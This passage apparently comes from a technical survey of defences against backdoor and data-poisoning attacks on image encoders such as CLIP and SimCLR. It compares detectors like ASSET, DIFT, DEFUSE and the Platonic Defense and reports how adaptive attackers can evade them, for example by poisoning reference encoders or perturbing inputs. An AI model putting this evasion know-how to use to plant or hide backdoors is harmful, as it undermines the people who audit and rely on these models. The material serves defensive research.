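A stamped airplane labelled "cat" gets a high CLIP score because CLIP classifies it as an airplane. A stamped cat with a correct label doesn't get a high CLIP score, because its label matches the image, but its model score is unusually low because the suspect network has learned the trigger within five passes. CGD flags the tenth of the images with the highest CLIP scores and the tenth with the lowest model scores. Its clean set leaves out the fifth with the highest CLIP scores and the fifth with the lowest model scores.

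After using CLIP to find the poisoned samples, CGD retrains the suspect network to fit the labels in the clean set, unlearn those in the flagged set, and move its predictions on flagged images towards CLIP's. Training only on the clean set left an average ASR of 86.3%, because the backdoor was already in the network. Adding the unlearning reduced the average to 53.5%, and adding CLIP's predictions reduced it to 0.1%.

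In the comparison with DBD, CGD kept the ASR at or below 0.7% for all eleven attacks, with an average clean accuracy of 93.2%. CGD took 1,154 seconds, including training the suspect network, while DBD took 26,971.

#### When CLIP has a backdoor

Xu and colleagues also gave CLIP a BadNets backdoor. Compared with the backdoor in the training data, it used either a different trigger, the same trigger with a different target class, or the same trigger and target class. After the defense, the ASR was at most 0.6% for both CLIP's trigger and the one in the training data.

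The last case is the hardest, because CLIP's predictions then match the false labels. CGD still succeeded because the suspect network's low loss exposed the patch. This depends on the network learning the trigger quickly, as it does with BadNets. Xu and colleagues didn't test a backdoored CLIP with a trigger that takes longer to learn.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so CGD had to rely on the second score alone. It reduced the ASR to 0.1% for the Blended attack and 8.6% for CTRL, but left BPP at 100%. When Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output on CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell to 11.6%, but the ASR stayed at or below 5%. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1% accuracy, so even the noisy CLIP provided some useful information.

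#### When the borrowed encoder stays in the classifier

CGD uses CLIP during training but doesn't include it in the final network. In transfer learning, the pretrained encoder becomes part of the classifier, and the user often trains only a new head. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, study users who lack the computing power to train more than the head. An attacker may have poisoned the encoder, the user's labelled data, or both with the same trigger. DBD doesn't suit this setting because its first stage trains the whole encoder.

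Even a clean encoder gave little protection when Yechao Zhang and colleagues trained a three-layer head on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The encoder had been pretrained on another dataset, STL-10, and a fifth of the images labelled as the target class carried the trigger. The ASR was 92.21% for BadNets and 89.12% for the Blended attack, far higher than Huang and colleagues had found with a head on their own frozen SimCLR encoder.

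Several differences could account for this. A three-layer head can use weak traces of a trigger that a single layer would miss. Huang and colleagues' encoder, unlike the borrowed one, had trained on the poisoned images, where matching stamped and unstamped views may have taught it to ignore the square. Training the encoder without the false labels therefore does not keep the backdoor out if the head can still detect the trigger in the encoder's features.

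When Yechao Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network, t-SNE plots showed the poisoned samples clearly separated from the clean ones. When they trained only the head, the boundary blurred or disappeared, yet the attacks succeeded about 90% of the time. A backdoor can therefore be present even when the plot shows no distinct cluster of poisoned samples.

A poisoned encoder is also a risk when the user's own data is clean. Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then fitted a head for CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 53.3% of clean images but only 18.1% of triggered ones. The trigger still caused errors on the new set of classes, although it no longer led to a target class chosen by the attacker.

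When the encoder and the data shared a trigger, Yechao Zhang and colleagues found no setting of two existing defenses that kept accuracy high and the ASR low. In one test on traffic signs, CBD reduced the ASR from 99.71% to 0.19%, but accuracy fell from 79.41% to 54.04%.

Yechao Zhang and colleagues' own framework, T-Core, finds parts of the data and the encoder that can be trusted instead of trying to identify every poisoned part. It starts with a few images from each class that, across several layers of the network, stay in the largest group and keep the same neighbours from their class. It expands this set and uses it to select trustworthy channels in the encoder, then trains the classifier while gradually admitting more images. They report that T-Core outperformed all 14 existing defenses they tested.

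The first step assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in each labelled class. On CIFAR-10, a poison-label attack breaks this assumption once it poisons more than 10% of the training set, because the target class has only 5,000 clean images.

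## Finding poisoned samples when the encoder was trained without labels

DBD's filter can't find poisoned samples whose labels are correct, and the encoder may already have learned the trigger by the time the filter runs. To keep the encoder clean, the defender has to use the images and their features to find the poisoned samples before or during the label-free stage.

### Detectors designed for supervised training

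Li and colleagues also tried several older detectors on their supervised and contrastive attacks, using the colour pattern on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the supervised loss of poisoned samples dropping early in training. It flags the images with the lowest loss at that stage and later makes the network unlearn them. The share of images it flags is called the isolation rate.

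| Isolation rate | Poisoned samples found, supervised | Poisoned samples found, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

At an isolation rate of 1%, ABL did little better on the contrastive encoder than random flagging, which would find 1% of the poisoned samples. Li and colleagues attribute the higher figures in the other rows mainly to the low poisoning rate. But at 5%, ABL found 39.6% of the poisoned samples and random flagging would find only 5%, so the contrastive loss does carry some information about the trigger. This information still isn't enough for a defense, because flagging a fifth of the dataset (10,000 images) leaves 182 of the 500 poisoned samples in place.

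SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues proposed in *Demon in the Variant*, treats each feature vector as a typical vector for its class plus some variation. It learns the usual variation from clean images, then tests whether two groups describe a class much better than one, as they should if the class contains a trigger cluster.

SCAn found far fewer images with the colour pattern when the encoder was trained without labels, and moderately fewer with a patch trigger. When 1% of clean images were wrongly flagged, it found 66.5% of the images with the colour pattern in the supervised network and 28.0% in the SimCLR encoder. The SimCLR figure was still 28.0% with 2% false alarms. For the patch trigger, SCAn found 85.5% and 76.7% respectively with 2% false alarms. The test was also easier than detection in a training set with 1% poisoning, because half of the 10,000 images that SCAn examined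 carried the trigger. At 1% poisoning, the group of triggered images would be much smaller.

Activation clustering splits each class's feature vectors into two clusters, flags the class whose clusters separate most clearly, and treats the smaller cluster in that class as poisoned. On the SimCLR encoder, the target class had a lower separation score than some clean classes, so the method flagged a clean class and missed the poisoned samples. Training without labels may not be the only cause, since Wang and colleagues found that activation clustering also missed a faint whole-image pattern in a supervised network.

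Detectors that examine the finished classifier had similar trouble. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found 1.1% of the triggered images in the contrastive attack. Neural Cleanse flags a class when its anomaly index exceeds 2. The patch attack had an index of 4.57 in the supervised network and 1.09 in the contrastive one. The index for the colour pattern was below 2 in both networks, so Neural Cleanse would have missed it.

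### ASSET and the comparison across training methods

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares its detector with seven others in 56 attack settings. The settings cover end-to-end supervised training, self-supervised training followed by a new head, and transfer learning on poisoned data.

In supervised training, the older detectors' results varied widely with the attack and the poisoning rate. All of them missed one recent clean-label attack with a nearly invisible trigger. In self-supervised training, none found more than 26% of the poisoned samples on average. The detectors that relied on feature vectors also did worse in transfer learning, because fine-tuning separates poisoned samples from clean ones less than training from scratch does.

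ASSET needs a small set of clean images, 1,000 in most of the experiments, but not their labels. It trains a separate detector network by alternating between two steps. The first lowers a loss on the clean set, and the second raises the same loss on the suspect data. For clean images in the suspect data, the two steps roughly cancel out, while poisoned images mainly experience the second. They should therefore end up with a higher loss. For unlabelled data, the loss is the variance of the network's $k$ output scores,

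$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar s)^2,$$

where $\bar s$ is their mean. Three equal scores give a loss of 0, and scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8.

At a low poisoning rate, the second step acts almost entirely on clean images and the separation disappears. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop, in which a small network uses features from the backdoored model to pick the most suspicious images in each batch. Only these go through the second step. The network can miss some poisoned images, as long as most of the images it picks are poisoned.

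Pan and colleagues report that ASSET's average detection rate exceeded the best alternative's by 69.3% in self-supervised training and 33.2% in transfer learning. These are presumably percentage points, which would put ASSET's rate at no more than about 95% in the self-supervised setting. They also found that patch attacks on self-supervised encoders had a success rate below 10% on CIFAR-10, even with the patch on half of the target class. So some of the poisoned samples that the older detectors missed may have had no effect on the encoder.

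Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists, using a result from statistics. The lowest possible average error when distinguishing two equally likely distributions $P$ and $Q$ is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV})$, where $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}$ is their total variation distance. If clean images never contain the trigger, the distance is 1 and the error is 0. That condition holds for almost any trigger, but the result doesn't help a defender find the right detector from 1,000 clean images, so the case for ASSET depends on its measured results.

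### Filtering by density

Li and colleagues built a filter on their observation that triggered images lie unusually close together in a contrastive encoder. The defender first trains an encoder on all the images, then groups their feature vectors with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method. DBSCAN forms a cluster where a minimum number of points lie within a set distance of each other. The filter deletes the densest clusters, and the defender trains a new encoder on the remaining images.

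This filter needs only a small, tight group to work, which probably explains why it succeeded where activation clustering failed. Activation clustering splits a class in two and tends to do so along the largest differences, which may come from ordinary variation such as pose or background.

The table shows the results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The missed samples are calculated from the poisoning rate and the share found.

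| Poisoning rate | Minimum cluster size | Poisoned samples found | Clean images lost | Poisoned samples missed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | about 17 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | about 100 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | about 30 | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | about 55 | 59.8% |

In the last row, the filter removed nearly 98% of the poisoned samples and almost no clean images, yet the new encoder still had an ASR of 59.8%.

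A few dozen remaining poisoned samples can do this because every triggered image left in the dataset still shows the target class. Deleting the others only makes the trigger rarer. Wang and colleagues could counteract the samples their filter missed by relabelling other samples, but this is impossible in an unlabelled dataset. The remaining poisoned samples also rarely appear in the same batch. With 55 left, a batch of 512 images contains about 0.6 of them on average, so SimCLR's loss seldom pushes two triggered images apart.

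The 100 poisoned samples that survived the filter at 1% poisoning did less damage than the 55 that survived at 5%, so the number of survivors doesn't fully explain the damage. The samples the filter left at 5% may have been more effective, or the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

OPTICS, a clustering method that depends less on its settings than DBSCAN does, found 99.6% of the poisoned samples at 1% poisoning without losing any clean images. It took 1.5 hours, while DBSCAN took about ten seconds. That seems acceptable for a defender who is training an encoder anyway, since the SimCLR stage of DBD takes much longer.

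Li and colleagues also tried pruning as a second defense after the filter. Their method removes the channels that could most amplify small input changes, which it estimates from the weights alone. Pruning reduced the ASR from 43.8% to 12.6% and accuracy from 81.8% to about 79.6%.

### Searching while the encoder trains

The density filter can run only after the first encoder has finished training, and retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *DIFT* (AAAI 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues instead search for poisoned samples during training.

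After each pass, DIFT measures the distance from every image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and picks the images with the smallest distances. Some of these are clean images in dense regions. To separate them from the poisoned ones, DIFT uses ten clean images per class as anchors and calculates each candidate's average distance to the anchors of the nearest class, which is larger for poisoned images than for clean ones. DIFT keeps only the candidates that it flags in pass after pass, until the set stops changing. It then uses label spreading, which passes labels between neighbouring points, to add similar images to the set.

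The anchor distances are also evidence about grouping. In the CTRL attack, every poisoned sample is an image of the target class, yet these samples were further from the target class's anchors than clean images were from the anchors of their nearest class. This suggests that poisoned samples form their own cluster in an encoder trained without labels. The result is more consistent with the tight packing that Li and colleagues measured than with a thorough mixture of poisoned and clean target-class images.

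Next, DIFT fine-tunes the encoder on the $n$ flagged images to break up the cluster. With feature vectors $h_i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i\rVert^2.$$

The first term pushes the flagged images apart, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps their vectors from growing without limit. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable. Training then continues on the remaining images, with the learning rate reset to its starting value.

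Jiang Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT against CTRL at 1% poisoning. The table gives the ASR for part of their comparison.

| Dataset and method | No defense | Density filter and retraining | Filter, retraining and pruning | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 27.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
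| ImageNet-100, MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 27.7% | 5.2% |

DIFT lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points on the two CIFAR datasets and by 3.3 to 4.4 points on ImageNet-100. Its lead over the density filter may be partly due to settings. The 47.4% in the first row is close to what Li and colleagues measured with their strict setting, and their looser setting left only 13.3%.

Without the fine-tuning step, the attack success rate for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%. Finding the poisoned samples partway through training is therefore not enough, because the encoder already responds to the trigger and training on clean images does not teach it to stop. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that training CLIP further on clean pairs with the caption loss barely weakened the backdoor.

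Jiang Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why triggered images cluster, but the trigger barely changes their bound at realistic poisoning rates. It enters the bound through the factor $1-\gamma^2(1-1/C)$, where $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate and $C\geq 1$ measures how strongly the trigger makes images resemble each other. At $\gamma = 0.01$, even an infinitely large $C$ lowers this factor by only 0.01%.

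### Disagreement with another model

PatchSearch, which Tejankar and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early detector for self-supervised training. It clusters the images and uses the clusters in place of class labels. It then cuts a suspicious patch out of one image and pastes it onto others. If many of them change cluster, the patch is probably a trigger. The method only works when the trigger is a visible patch that the defender can cut out, so it misses overlays and colour patterns.

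*DEFUSE* (2026) instead checks whether an image's feature vector matches its content. The defender adapts a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a picture from the suspect encoder's feature vector. If the encoder maps a triggered airplane to the region of lorikeets, the picture should show a lorikeet or something meaningless. A trusted reference encoder $\phi$, by default the public model DINOv2, then compares the two images:

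$$s(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(g(f(x)))\big),$$

where $f$ is the suspect encoder and $g$ is the generator. A low score marks the image as triggered.

On test sets with apparently equal numbers of clean and triggered images, DEFUSE found 75.5% to 98.0% of the triggered images across four data-poisoning attacks, and 77.0% to 92.3% of the images it flagged carried the trigger. Triggered images make up a much smaller share of poisoned training sets. For the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, the results imply that DEFUSE wrongly flagged about 20% of clean images. At that rate, if 1% of the training images were poisoned, about 96 of every 100 flagged images would be clean.

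A second experiment poisoned 1% of the data and let each detector delete at most 10%. The table compares the patch attack on a self-supervised encoder with an attack on CLIP that changes captions to "banana". Hanxun Huang and colleagues designed the local outlier detector for CLIP. The added classifier uses 10,000 clean images to help it learn to recognise poisoned samples.

| Detector | Patch attack: found | Patch attack: ASR | False captions: found | False captions: ASR |
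|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.2% | – | 95.2% |
| Local outliers | 8.5% | 70.9% | 93.8% | 2.1% |
| PatchSearch | 23.1% | 58.1% | 11.5% | 87.0% |
| PatchSearch with classifier | 98.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 93.0% |
| DEFUSE | 43.8% | 49.1% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| DEFUSE with classifier | 99.8% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.1% |

DEFUSE alone removed nearly half of the poisoned samples in the patch attack, but the ASR hardly changed. In the second row, the ASR rose by almost 20 points after the detector removed a few poisoned samples, so differences of that size between single runs may mean little.

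The gap between 43.8% and 92.6% probably reflects which images carry the trigger. In the caption attack, the poisoned images have varied subjects, and the encoder moves their feature vectors towards those of bananas, so the vectors no longer match the images' content. In the patch attack, every poisoned image shows a lorikeet. If the encoder places it among the other lorikeets, the generated picture also shows a lorikeet and the detector finds no mismatch. A detector that relies on such mismatches can therefore recognise a triggered airplane at test time but miss the stamped lorikeets from which the encoder learned the trigger.

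*DEFUSE* also states that the local-density property doesn't hold for purely visual contrastive encoders. The chance-level result in the second row supports this for a detector that searches for isolated images, but it isn't evidence against DIFT or the density filter, which search for crowded ones.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares feature vectors directly, without a generator. It builds on the hypothesis that large encoders trained separately come to represent images in similar ways. If two of them represent an image similarly and the suspect encoder represents it differently, the image may carry a trigger. The threat model is a user downloading a poisoned encoder, so the defense works at test time without access to the training data.

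The defender trains a small network on clean images to assign an energy $E$ to a feature vector $Z$ from the suspect encoder and the vectors $R$ from the reference encoders. The energy should be low when all of them come from the same image and high when $Z$ comes from a different one. For an ideal energy function, Tuo Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E]\geq I(Z;R),$$

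so the gap is at least the mutual information between the suspect and reference vectors. The theorem treats a triggered image as if its vector came from an unrelated image. That is reasonable for an airplane mapped to another class, but not for a triggered image of the target class, whose vector may still suit its content.

A second network repairs suspicious vectors by moving them towards values inferred from the references. Across seven attacks on self-supervised image encoders, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images was 77.47%. In two attacks on CLIP, the average ASR fell to zero.

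The need for trusted encoders is awkward for decoupled training, because a defender who has two of them could fit a head to one and skip training an encoder on suspect images. This would not work if the suspect images differ too much from the images the public models learned from.

### What the detectors assume about the attack

| Detector | Basis of detection | What the defender needs | When detection should work |
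|---|---|---|---|
| Density filter | trigger cluster | the suspect images | triggered images pack more tightly than clean ones |
| DIFT | trigger cluster | ten clean images per class | the same, and the cluster lies away from every class |
| PatchSearch | effect of pasting a patch | the suspect images | the trigger is a visible patch |
| ASSET | contrast with clean images | a small clean set without labels | at most half of the data is poisoned |
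| DEFUSE | disagreement with a reference encoder | an image generator and a reference encoder | the feature vector doesn't fit the content |
| Platonic Defense | disagreement with reference encoders | trusted encoders and clean images | the same |

An attacker who knows the defense can try to break these conditions. To evade the first two detectors, they would have to spread triggered images out in feature space, which is difficult for someone who can only supply training data.

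*DEFUSE* tests an attacker who can compute through the whole detector and alter each test image slightly to raise its score. Changing pixel values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 lowered to 78% the probability that a random triggered image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Adding random noise to the altered images raised that probability to 90%. Poisoning the generator's training data had little effect, even with 30,000 triggered images, about 3.3% of the total.

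Tuo Chen and colleagues gave the attacker access to the reference encoders. With four clean references, the ASR was zero. Poisoning SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7%, but poisoning any one of the other three left it at zero. When they poisoned both SigLIP2 and DINOv2, the defense's default pair, the ASR was 70.3%.
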